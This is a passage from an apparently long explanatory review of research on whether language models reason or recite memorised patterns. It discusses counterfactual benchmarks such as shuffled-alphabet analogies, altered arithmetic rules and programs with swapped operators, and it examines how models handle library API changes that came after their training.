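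A stronger model wasn't always better at adapting. When Wu and colleagues rotated the compass directions by 180 degrees, PaLM-2 placed the objects correctly in 91% of rooms and GPT-4 in only 9%. They suggest that the two models had seen different data, or that more capable models rely more heavily on what they have learned when a task contradicts it. On most tasks, though, models that did well on the usual version also did well on the altered one. Partly for this reason, they conclude that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum".

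They didn't test people on the tasks. They expect that people would adapt given enough time, though people might do worse when hurried. That is plausible for base 9, but less obvious for guitar chords in an unfamiliar tuning. Without human scores, it's hard to say how large a drop to expect from a solver that does reason.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers tested people as well as models in a dispute about letter-string analogies, puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying how people make analogies. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle, and the psychologists concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason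 by analogy, meaning one that nobody had trained it for directly.

Letter-string puzzles appear on many web pages, so GPT-3 may have seen some of them in training. It had certainly seen the alphabet in its usual order. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore shuffled the alphabet and printed the new order in the prompt. This is a puzzle of the kind they used, except that their letters had spaces between them:

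> Alphabet: xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse
>
> If qahv becomes qahm, what does kwbf become?

In this alphabet, m comes two places after v, so the rule is to move the last letter forward two places. The letter two places after f is t, so the answer is kwbt.

GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle, while 121 students did about as well as on the ordinary versions. The two exceptions were removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order. In both, the answer contains only letters already in the question, so the model doesn't have to find a new one in the alphabet.

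Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test. They made 28 shuffled alphabets, moving between 2 and 20 letters in each, and gave the puzzles to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On simple puzzles, people's accuracy stayed high while the models' fell sharply. On more complex puzzles, such as those that also reversed the order or added distracting letters, both did poorly even with the normal alphabet, and the difference was less clear.

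A shuffled alphabet conflicts with what a model knows about the order of letters. Lewis and Mitchell also made alphabets out of symbols with no usual order, which are new to a model but conflict with little it has learned. The models' scores on simple puzzles dropped sharply with these alphabets too, so knowledge of the usual alphabet can't be the only cause of the errors.

### The counting objection

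In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that a shuffled alphabet also tests counting. To solve the puzzle above, a model has to work out that v is sixteenth and m is eighteenth, and language models were known to count badly. With the ordinary alphabet, a model can rely on remembering which letter follows which.

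They then gave puzzles from the shuffled alphabet to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, without telling it to use code for counting. On the puzzle above, it wrote a short program to look up each letter's position, identified that the last letter had moved by two, and used more code to find the answer. Going by the paper's list of errors, it solved 40 of 60 puzzles when letters moved by one place and 30 of 60 when they moved by two. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the 196 people who took the same test, while GPT-4 without code did much worse than people.

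Webb and colleagues also addressed the concern that Hodel and West's puzzles, which were public by then, were in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 with code did about as well with a newly shuffled alphabet as with Hodel and West's. Without code, a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended before the puzzles appeared did about as badly as the newer one.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could identify the analogy. A system that writes a program to find the rule and then applies it to new letters isn't copying a remembered answer. The counting explanation also fits Hodel and West's results, since GPT-3 did best on the two types of puzzle that don't require a new letter.

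But some or all of the improvement could have come from written reasoning rather than counting. The version without code was instructed to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Webb and colleagues didn't test a version that reasoned in writing without code.

Many of the puzzles also need very little counting. When a letter moves by one place, the solver can find it in the printed alphabet and read off its neighbour. Lewis and Mitchell tested this skill by asking the models for the letter before or after a given one, and the models were generally accurate. So the models could usually find a neighbour when asked, but often failed when they first had to work out that the puzzle required it. Hodel and West used a weaker check. They counted GPT-3 as able to process the changes because it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on nearly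 every type of puzzle after a smaller alteration.

Even when it could use code, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong on puzzles that extended a sequence by a letter two places on. In those nine, it assumed that the step was one place, as in an ordinary alphabetical sequence. Using code to measure the step would have corrected that assumption, but it didn't do so.

GPT-4 also failed all 20 puzzles that asked it to repair a sequence with one wrong letter. Webb and colleagues point out that 16 of these answers followed another valid rule, and that people make such errors at a similar rate. Across all puzzle types, 46% of GPT-4's errors with code followed another valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier data. A puzzle with more than one defensible answer isn't an ideal test of reasoning, for people or models.

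Counting can't easily explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's original study included grids of digits with the bottom-right entry missing. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap to a random place in the grid, people did as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or the models.

Hodel and West argue that human scores can't prove or disprove that a model reasons. Adults would probably beat children at these puzzles, and nobody would conclude that children can't make analogies. The scores do show whether an altered puzzle is still reasonable. Webb had expected the changes to make the puzzles much harder for people too, but in Hodel and West's experiment they didn't. In Webb and colleagues' own data, though, people found steps of two places harder than steps of one.

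The dispute is about models from 2024 and earlier. Lewis and Mitchell left out step-by-step prompts and reasoning models because they were testing a claim about what GPT-3 could do without such help. They found that GPT-3 and the two later models were less robust than people under those conditions. The reply shows that GPT-4 could do considerably better when it had a way to keep track of the letters and space to write out its reasoning.

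### Subtracting before multiplying

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested whether models would follow a false rule in mathematics. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, so that each contradicted a standard rule. Gemini also wrote new solutions using the false rules.

One problem changes the order of operations. American schools teach it as PEMDAS: parentheses, exponents, multiplication and division, then addition and subtraction. The problem uses PESAMD, which puts subtraction and addition before multiplication and division. The model has to evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) when x is 0. Under the new rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2), or −6, and dividing by −2 gives 3. The model multiplied first, as usual, got a numerator of −2, and answered 1.

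The researchers used two open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have about 3 and 7 billion weights. They trained both on ordinary MATH problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and then tested them without tools. The 7B model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems but 41.2% across all the rewritten ones, including PESAMD. The 3B model scored 64.2% on ordinary problems and 36.0% on rewritten ones.

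Chen and colleagues call the failure on PESAMD "definitive evidence" that the model recites what it knows instead of reasoning flexibly. The scores don't support such a strong claim. An answer counted as correct only if it applied the false rule, so a model that always recited the standard rule should have scored close to zero. Both models kept about 55% of their usual accuracy. The paper shows three answers that followed the standard rule, but doesn't report what share of all the errors did so. Some errors could have come from misapplying the false rule.

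Some of the problems are also questionable. One asks for the number of divisors of 12 under a rule that adds two numbers where the standard formula multiplies them. The expected answer is 5, but the model answered 6, which is how many divisors 12 actually has (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12). A question can change the order of operations without saying anything false, because that order is a convention. But the number of divisors of 12 is a fact, and a model may answer 6 because that is the true number.

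Three doctoral students reviewed 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. If that sample is typical, ambiguous or unsolvable questions can explain only a small part of either model's drop. But neither criterion covered whether Gemini's solutions were correct, and any wrong solution would count against the models. The rewritten problems also came from only part of the ordinary test set, so the two scores aren't based on exactly matching sets of questions.

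The extra training may have made the models worse at the rewritten problems. It rewarded correct answers under the standard rules, which could have strengthened the models' habit of following those rules. The paper gives scores on the rewritten problems only for models that had this training, so we can't tell how they would have done without it.

The models were also small, which further limits the conclusion. Rewording school mathematics problems hurt small models' performance more than large ones', and in the 2023 experiments with flipped labels, larger models were better at following examples that contradicted their priors. A 7B model that keeps to PEMDAS is therefore weak evidence that a model many times its size would do the same. But larger models don't always adapt well, since GPT-4 did far worse than PaLM-2 when researchers rotated the compass directions by 180 degrees. Chen and colleagues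 acknowledge that their main experiments focus on one family of models and that they didn't test the leading commercial ones.

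## Programs whose operators have been given new meanings

Python lets a programmer reassign the names of its built-in functions. Normally `len("abc")` returns 3, the length of the text, and `print("abc")` displays the text. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `print` measures text and `len` displays it. That line is in the program, so a reader doesn't need outside documentation to know about the change. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone and colleagues (2023) swapped two built-in function names and found that larger models preferred the old meanings more strongly.

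In the flipped-label experiments of the same year, by contrast, larger models adapted better. The trends may differ because those prompts repeated the new meaning in every example, whereas a swap can be stated just once in a program that otherwise looks ordinary.

If a model does worse on a program after two operators swap meanings, that result alone can't show whether the new meanings caused trouble by conflicting with the usual ones or just by being unfamiliar. To separate these causes, researchers have to compare both kinds of change in the same programs.

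### A small language with its rules in the prompt

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, using a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench. Its programs are written in C\*, a cut-down version of C with whole numbers, assignments, conditions, loops and little else. Each prompt contains a program, one worked example and the language's formal semantics, a list of rules for what every symbol does. The model has to give the final value of every variable, and its answer counts as correct only if all the values are right.

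An interpreter runs each program under the same rules to produce the correct answer. This makes the answers more trustworthy than those for the mathematics problems with false rules, where a language model also wrote the solutions.

The easiest set has 162 programs with a median length of 19 lines. The researchers adapted them by hand from solutions to public coding problems and replaced meaningful variable names with random strings, so that a model couldn't infer what a program does from a name like "maxIter".

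In simplified form, the standard rule for addition is:

> If v3 = v1 + v2, then (v1 + v2) becomes v3.

The first plus sign is ordinary arithmetic and the second is a symbol in the program. The researchers altered the rules in two ways. In KeywordSwap, pairs of operators exchange meanings: + with −, \* with /, < with >, <= with >=, "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". The rule above then has v1 − v2 in its first half, so "+" subtracts, which conflicts with what the model learned in training. KeywordObf (for "obfuscation") replaces each operator and keyword with a character from the Caucasian Albanian script, which will rarely have appeared in training data. The meanings given to these characters are therefore new to the model but don't conflict with what it learned.

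Here is a three-line program, without the lines that declare its variables:

```
a = 6;
b = 2;
c = ((a + b) * b);
```

For the obfuscated version, let § stand for the character that assigns a value, ¤ for the one that adds and ¶ for the one that multiplies:

```
a § 6;
b § 2;
c § ((a ¤ b) ¶ b);
```

The first two lines set a to 6 and b to 2 under all three sets of rules. The third line works out as follows:

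| Rules | Inner bracket | Final value of c |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 + 2 = 8 | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| KeywordSwap | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 |
| KeywordObf | 6 + 2 = 8 | 8 × 2 = 16 |

A model that uses the usual meanings of both operators answers 16. A model that applies only the new meaning of the plus sign answers 8, and one that applies only the new meaning of the asterisk answers 4.

The researchers wrote the rules in two notations. Small-step operational semantics breaks execution into tiny steps and needs 78 rules for this language, while K semantics uses 36 coarser ones. To check that the models could read both, the researchers gave them five-option multiple-choice questions in which they had to choose the English description that matched a rule or the rule that matched a description. The wrong options came from closely related rules where possible. Most models scored near the maximum on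 all three sets of rules. The exceptions were Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini, which scored only about 80–90% when choosing a small-step rule to match a description.

For most of the models, then, later failures probably don't come from misreading the notation. Recognizing a rule is much easier than applying it correctly throughout a program, as it was for GPT-4 with the rotated compass directions.

### When plus means minus

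The table shows final-state accuracy, in percent, on the short programs with the rules written in K semantics. The models worked from the prompt alone, without tools. All are reasoning models except Qwen2.5, which the researchers tested with and without an instruction to reason step by step. DeepSeek-Qwen and DeepSeek-Llama are Qwen and Llama models further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model (2024–2025) | Standard | Swapped | Obfuscated |
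|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 88 | 2 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, step by step | 77 | 8 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, answer only | 29 | 4 | 12 |

The full results cover eleven models in two notations, with four of the models tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 30 comparisons between the swap and the obfuscation. The swapped score is lower in 29 of them. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro with K semantics.

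Obfuscation does less harm than the swap, even though it replaces all twenty operators and keywords while the swap changes only twelve. It also makes prompts longer, because a model's software splits rare characters into several tokens. Obfuscation is probably less harmful because models don't associate characters from a forgotten alphabet with any particular operation, so the definition in the prompt is their only guide. Training has taught them to strongly associate "+" with addition, so a new definition has to outweigh that association every time the symbol appears, and a single lapse can make the final answer wrong.

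Reasoning step by step helped much more with obfuscated programs than with programs whose operators had been swapped. On obfuscated programs, it raised both Qwen2.5 32B and Llama-3.3 70B from 12% to 56%. On swapped ones, Qwen2.5 32B rose only from 4% to 8%, and Llama-3.3 70B fell from 4% to 3%. Written steps let a model look up a definition and keep track of the variables, but they don't help if it reads "+" as addition in every step.

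The prompt even included a demonstration of the new meaning. Its worked example sets two variables to 10 and 23 and adds them to get 33. The template has a slot for the addition symbol, so the swapped version presumably showed 10 − 23 with 33 as the answer.

The evidence that models fell back on the old meanings is indirect. Thimmaiah and colleagues report accuracy, but not how many wrong answers matched what the standard rules would give, like 16 in the example above. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the text of the swapped programs changed. In one passage they are identical in text to the standard ones, but in another the models receive "the transformed program". If the text stayed the same, `while (i <= n)` would now mean `while (i >= n)`, so some loops would run a different number of times and the two versions might not be equally hard. If the researchers rewrote the programs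 to match the new rules, both versions would execute the same way.

To check whether the extra tokens taken up by rare characters explained the difficulty of obfuscated programs, the researchers replaced those characters with single-token symbols and tested GPT-4o-mini again. Its accuracy didn't improve. With K semantics it went from 8.2% to 6.2%, and with step-by-step reasoning from 18.1% to 16.9%. However, the main results give 38% for the same model, prompt and set of rare characters, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The check also covers only one fairly weak model, so longer prompts might matter more for others.

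### The effect depends on the task and the notation

QwQ 32B got 71% of the programs with swapped operator meanings right with K semantics and 7% with small-step semantics. The operators had the same new meanings in both notations, and QwQ scored 98% on standard programs in each. Differences between repeated runs were far too small to explain the gap.

One possible reason is that K semantics labels the underlying arithmetic. Its rule for addition has an ordinary symbol on the left and "+Int", for integer addition, on the right, which makes it easier to tell the program's symbols from the mathematics. But o3-mini scored 63% with small-step semantics and 41% with K semantics, so this can't be the whole explanation. A single score for how well a model overrides its priors would be misleading when results depend this much on how the rules are written.

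The researchers also gave the models single statements and asked only which rules apply, and in what order. On this task, the swap didn't generally reduce accuracy more than obfuscation did. With K semantics, accuracy was higher on swapped statements in eight of the fifteen set-ups and higher on obfuscated ones in five, with two ties. Thimmaiah and colleagues interpret the drops under KeywordSwap as persistent reliance on old meanings, but for most models unfamiliar symbols caused drops of a similar size, so the old meanings needn't be responsible. Exceptions included o3-mini, which fell from 93% to 65% with the swap but only to 84% with obfuscation.

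The difference between the two tasks may arise because a model has to go back to the list to name a rule by its number, but can answer 6 + 2 without the list and so more easily fall back on the usual meaning of +.

### What Gemini's result rules out

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97% of the short swapped programs with K semantics and 98% with small-step semantics. It couldn't have done this by relying on the old meanings. DeepSeek-Llama 70B solved 88% of the standard programs but only 2% of the swapped ones, which suggests that very few programs have the same answer under both sets of rules. Gemini also probably didn't memorize the test, because the paper first appeared in October 2025, months after Google released the model.

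So at least one language model can follow definitions that contradict its training, without tools, in programs of this length. Gemini may have translated each program back into ordinary C before executing it, but it would still have needed the new definitions to do the translation.

The results also differ from the 2023 finding that larger models rely more heavily on old meanings. Google and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, but the open models can be compared. On the swapped programs with K semantics, Qwen2.5 with step-by-step reasoning scored 8%, DeepSeek-Qwen 21% and QwQ 71%, though all three have 32 billion weights. DeepSeek-Llama, with more than twice as many weights, scored 2%. At these sizes, training evidently affects the score more than size does.

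### Longer programs and complete traces

PLSemanticsBench has two harder sets of programs. The first consists of solutions to competition problems, which a language model translated from C++. The second comes from a fuzzer, a tool that generates random programs, usually to test compilers. The fuzzer's programs are much longer and more complex than anything a person would normally write, with conditions and loops nested many levels deep. The table gives accuracy in percent with K semantics.

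| Programs | Median lines | Model | Standard | Swapped | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| | | GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Translated by a model | 106 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 85 | 91 |
| | | GPT-5-mini | 96 | 76 | 86 |
| Generated by a fuzzer | 794 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 26 | 49 |
| | | GPT-5-mini | 51 | 14 | 23 |

On the fuzzer's programs, Gemini lost 43 points with the swap and 20 with obfuscation. The old meanings therefore seem to affect Gemini too. It can apply the new ones in a short program but does so much less reliably in a long one. The fuzzer's programs differ from the translated ones far more in the amount of code and in how values depend on one another than in the number of steps they take to run, which has a median of 190 for the fuzzer's programs and 180 for the translated ones. The number of steps therefore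 probably isn't the main reason Gemini is less reliable on the long programs.

Some of these results look worse than they are because a program counts as correct only if every variable is right. On the obfuscated fuzzer programs, which use unfamiliar symbols, Gemini got every value right in only 49% of the programs, but it gave the correct value for an average of 85% of the variables that a program assigns. That is slightly below the 94% it averaged under the standard rules. When familiar symbols swapped meanings, its average fell much further, to about 53%.

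The hardest task was to write out a complete trace of a short program, giving every rule in order and the values of all variables after each step. Only four models ever produced a correct one. These are their scores in percent:

| Model (2025) | K: standard | K: swapped | K: obfuscated | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 25 | 25 | 32 | 35 | 35 |
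| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 14 | 17 | 17 | 15 | 17 |
| o3-mini | 19 | 3 | 13 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| QwQ 32B | 18 | 16 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These low scores are little evidence of how models handle new meanings. Gemini did no worse with altered rules than with standard ones, and under the standard rules it gave the right final values for every short program but a correct K trace for only a quarter of them. It struggled to produce a long record without a single mistake, since small errors add up. The swap did, however, clearly hurt o3-mini with K semantics.

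### Does the title fit the results?

The title's claim that language models rely on priors rather than programming language semantics fits Qwen2.5, Llama-3.3, GPT-4o-mini and the DeepSeek models, which rarely solved a swapped program. It is wrong about Gemini 2.5 Pro on short programs, and too strong for GPT-5-mini, which solved 79% of them in both notations. A model that relied only on its priors would have scored close to zero.

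Some models also benefited from the standard rules. Without any rules in the prompt, Gemini solved 93% of the short programs and o3-mini 94%. With the standard rules in K semantics, both solved all of them. But Qwen2.5 32B fell from 50% to 29% when it had to answer without reasoning, so the long list of formal rules hindered it even though they agreed with what it had learned.

The abstract, however, understates the worst results. It gives drops of "as much as 40-60% points", but with small-step semantics DeepSeek-Qwen 32B fell from 95% to 3%. Most of the models followed their priors when familiar operators changed meaning, a few mostly followed the new rules, and even the best became unreliable in long programs.

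The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and calls this ability "largely unsolved". The eleven models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, and all of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were behind the frontier by October 2026, so the results don't show how the leading models of that date would do. The paper also reports no scores for people, who would surely make some mistakes too when tracing a program in which plus means minus.

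### Will the program run?

A model that can follow new rules might still fail a task because it requires long calculations, so the same group tried a task with a much shorter answer. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a program would run successfully or stop with an error and, if it would stop, which rule was responsible. They took 491 working programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five broken copies of each, for a total of 2,946 programs. Each broken copy contains a "break" or "continue" command outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, or an undeclared variable. Random guessing scores about 16–18%.

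The tests covered only open models with at most 32 billion weights. The newest were small models from the Ministral 3 family, released by the French company Mistral, and none of the models tested was at the frontier. The table shows the percentage scores of the three strongest models on the programs written by people, with K semantics and written reasoning.

| Model | Standard | Swapped | Obfuscated |
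|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99 | 81 | 72 |

Across all the models and both notations, the median drop on these programs was 19 points with the swap and 32 with obfuscation. This reverses the order found in PLSemanticsBench, although the swap still hurt two of the three strongest models more than obfuscation did. The reversal might seem to show that conflict with a prior isn't so harmful.

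The choice of errors offers a better explanation. The swap leaves "break", "continue" and the remainder operator unchanged, and does not affect undeclared variables. Only division by zero involves an operator with a new meaning. Under the swapped rules, a program divides 3045 by zero by writing `3045 * 0`. A model that ignores the swap treats this as multiplication and answers that the program will run. It can still be right about the other four kinds of error and the working programs, which make up five-sixths (83%) of the test.

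No model scored above 81% with the swap on any set of programs, so a model could have reached any overall score in the study while ignoring the new meanings. Marinov and colleagues did find that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap, and they suggest a bias towards the standard meaning of the division sign. Obfuscation, by contrast, changes the symbols involved in four of the five errors, and the models had most trouble with the two that depend on the words "break" and "continue".

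Both tests included DeepSeek-Qwen 32B. With the swapped rules in small-step semantics, it predicted the final values correctly for 3% of the short programs, but it gave the right verdict on 71% of the programs in the later study. The higher score does not necessarily mean it was better at reading "+" as minus, because the verdict seldom depended on that.

The scoring also requires the correct rule number. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified a remainder after division by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, so its answer was marked wrong. On the programs written by people, such mistakes were less common than declaring a broken program valid. On the fuzzer's programs, wrong rule numbers were much more common, and DeepSeek-Qwen's accuracy with K semantics fell to 89% under the standard rules, 68% with obfuscation and 58% with the swap.

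## Software libraries that have changed since training

Programmers often face a milder version of the problem in experiments that make a plus sign subtract. Most programs rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that other people maintain. A library's application programming interface (API) is the set of functions it offers, with their names and arguments. Maintainers add and rename functions, change their arguments, and deprecate old ones, which usually means that the old ones still work but will later disappear. These changes don't update a model's weights.

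Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, tracked the popular Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy across 29 versions. Depending on the library, between 33% and 71% of the functions appeared, disappeared or changed their arguments. Old usage survives in public code, which models learn from. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replaced only 22% of deprecated calls, and another that 37.4% of the calls GPT-3.5 suggested were deprecated. GPT-3.5 is old, but newer models also learn from code that nobody has updated.

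### Why a model writes the old call

The model may have made the error because it had no information about the new version, which came out after the training cutoff and isn't described in the prompt. In that case, as in the clip example without documentation, the error is not evidence either way about whether the model can reason.

A model may also have seen several versions of a library in training and produced the most common form of a call. Training data mixes code for many versions, often without labeling them. Even if the prompt names a version, the model may never have learned which form belongs to it, or may have learned this but still produced a more familiar form. Both failures can result in the same wrong call, so the error is weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

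The most informative case is when the prompt describes the change and the model still writes the old form. A prompt that only names a version, such as "Use seaborn 0.13.0", doesn't create this case because it indicates which facts the model needs without supplying them.

### A violin plot in seaborn 0.13.0

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of how models choose between library versions. The researchers spent about 350 hours reading the change logs of 26 Python libraries and writing 328 problems about changes that break old code. Each problem specifies a library version released between 2014 and 2023. Most of the models had training data from that period, so the test is meant to show whether a model can write code for the right version when it has seen several. The researchers install the exact version and run the model's code against hidden tests.

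One problem asks for a function that draws a violin plot with the seaborn library, version 0.13.0, and scales the bandwidth to 1.5. A violin plot shows the distribution of a set of values as a smooth outline, and the bandwidth controls how smooth it is. GPT-4o-mini wrote:

```
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)
```

Version 0.13.0 deprecates `bw` and replaces it with two arguments. `bw_method` chooses the rule for calculating the bandwidth, and `bw_adjust` multiplies the result. A call in the new form could be:

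```
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data,
               bw_method='scott', bw_adjust=1.5)
```

The test rejected GPT-4o-mini's answer with a message that `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` should replace `bw`. The message came from the test, not from seaborn. Deprecated arguments usually keep working for a while, so the rejected code may well have drawn a plot. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) avoids this problem in its benchmark, VersionExec, by discarding any task whose solution passes under both the old and the new version.

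The cause of the mistake is also uncertain. Seaborn 0.13.0 came out in late 2023, close to the end of GPT-4o-mini's training data, so that data can have included very little code in the new form. The model may simply not have learned the change.

### Documentation, error messages and tools

The table shows the percentage of GitChameleon problems that models solved when told only the library version, when given documentation that a search program had retrieved, and when shown the error message from a failed attempt. The models had no other tools.

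| Model (2024–2025) | Version named | Retrieved documentation | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.2 | 43.3 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 52.1 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.8 | 37.8 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.2 | 48.8 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
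| Grok 3 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 67.1 |

The preprint, *GitChameleon* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025), already included the scores without help and those after an error message. The 2026 version adds a few newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest score without help, at 55.2%.

Asking models to reason step by step had mixed effects. It raised o3-mini's score from 44.5% to 50.9% but lowered o1's from 51.2% to 41.2% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 44.2% to 24.1%. Reasoning can't supply an argument name that a model doesn't remember, but that doesn't explain why some scores fell so far.

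Documentation helped most models, and Claude Sonnet 4 did best with it, at 59.4%. The search program put three of 536 documents into each prompt and found only about half of the relevant ones, so many of the remaining failures may be due to missing information rather than models ignoring the documentation.

Error messages helped more. When an answer failed, the researchers gave the model the error from a separate, visible test, along with the model's own explanation of its code, and let it try again. GPT-4.1-nano's score doubled, and it did about as well as the full GPT-4.1. This suggests that the small model mostly didn't know the right call and could write the code once it had a hint. Some error messages give away the answer, as the violin plot's does. Some corrections passed only the visible test. GPT-4.1 rose from 49.1% to 76.8% on the visible tests, but only from 48.5% to 63.4% on the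 hidden ones.

Misra and colleagues also tested agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems with no tools, but only 24–34%, depending on the search tool, when it could search the web but not run code. When it could also run code in an environment with the right libraries installed, it solved 33–50%. Adding code execution raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 40–44% to 51–55% but made little difference to Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

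Commercial coding assistants could search the internet and run commands, but they did little better than the models they used. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48.8%, the same as the model alone. Two other assistants, Cline and Goose, solved about 55% with GPT-4.1, compared with 48.5% for GPT-4.1 alone. For example, an assistant called Zencoder had to calculate a Bessel function with PyTorch 1.10, which has it built in. Zencoder searched the web three times, couldn't confirm that the function existed in that version, and wrote its own. Its approximation was too inaccurate for large numbers and failed the test.

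One of the paper's examples is misleading. It contrasts Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used the new way of customizing output in the web library Flask, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used one that no longer exists. But Gemini's starting code already contained the new class, so Gemini didn't have to recall it, and Claude's answer appears to belong to a different problem. The example is therefore not evidence of which model recalls the new interface better.

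Misra and colleagues designed GitChameleon to measure whether models retain knowledge of particular library versions. It isn't mainly a test of reasoning, and they don't claim that it is. Most of the reference solutions contain fewer than five logical operations. Some failures also have causes unrelated to versions. For example, when asked for the logarithm of a probability in PyTorch 1.9, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used functions that exist in that version and a mathematically correct formula, but the calculation breaks down for very negative inputs.

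### Does naming the version help?

Cipollone and colleagues tried to separate knowledge of a library from knowledge of its versions. They took code from public projects, removed a call, and asked models to fill it in. They then added a description of the missing function to the prompt, without its name, and later added the version number. They gave the models no tools and no extended reasoning.

The description improved accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but the version number brought no measurable gain. The paper concludes that most models are "version-oblivious". This result is less striking than it sounds, because only about one in six or seven of the functions in this task had changed between versions. For the rest, the right answer is the same whichever version the prompt names, so naming the version could not raise the average over all calls by much. The gain from the description doesn't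 show that models can use documentation about a change either, because the description mainly tells the model which function the programmer wanted.

Across the benchmark's tasks, even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed than on those that hadn't. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family were more accurate overall than smaller ones, but their scores fell just as much on newer library versions. In most errors, the model called a real function from the right library that didn't fit the task. In a smaller share, the call would have been right in another version. Recently added functions also appear in less code than old ones, so part of the gap may come from rarity rather than confusion between versions.

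### Thirty Rust projects

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) introduces UpdatedAPI, a benchmark for testing models on library changes they haven't seen. The researchers started with the 100 most downloaded libraries for the programming language Rust that had released a new minor or major version in the previous six months. An AI coding tool, Codex with GPT-5.3, picked out those whose public interface had changed and wrote small programs that needed the changed parts. The researchers checked the resulting 30 projects by hand, then removed the code that used the new interface. The model being tested had to fill in the missing code, about six functions per project on average. The prompt contained the project's files and tests, but no instruction to look up what had changed and no tool for doing so.

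Rust suits this test because its compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can execute, catches many mistakes before the code runs. If a function now takes two arguments and the model supplies three, the compiler reports both numbers. A harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, passed these messages back to the model and let it try again up to 15 times.

The researchers also tested giving the model feedback before it finishes a program. Their software closes the unfinished program's open brackets, fills the gaps with placeholders and sends the result to the ordinary compiler. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could fix, the model starts again with the error message in its prompt. The model can restart up to ten times, after which the software checks only finished programs.

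Each model attempted every project twice. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed all their tests and the percentage that failed to compile.

| Model (2026) | Passed, no feedback | Passed, feedback at end | Passed, early feedback | Didn't compile, no feedback | Didn't compile, feedback at end | Didn't compile, early feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 85.0 | 86.7 | 51.7 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
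| GPT-5.3 Codex | 35.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.7 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 68.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 36.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.0 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 80.0 | 45.0 | 16.7 |
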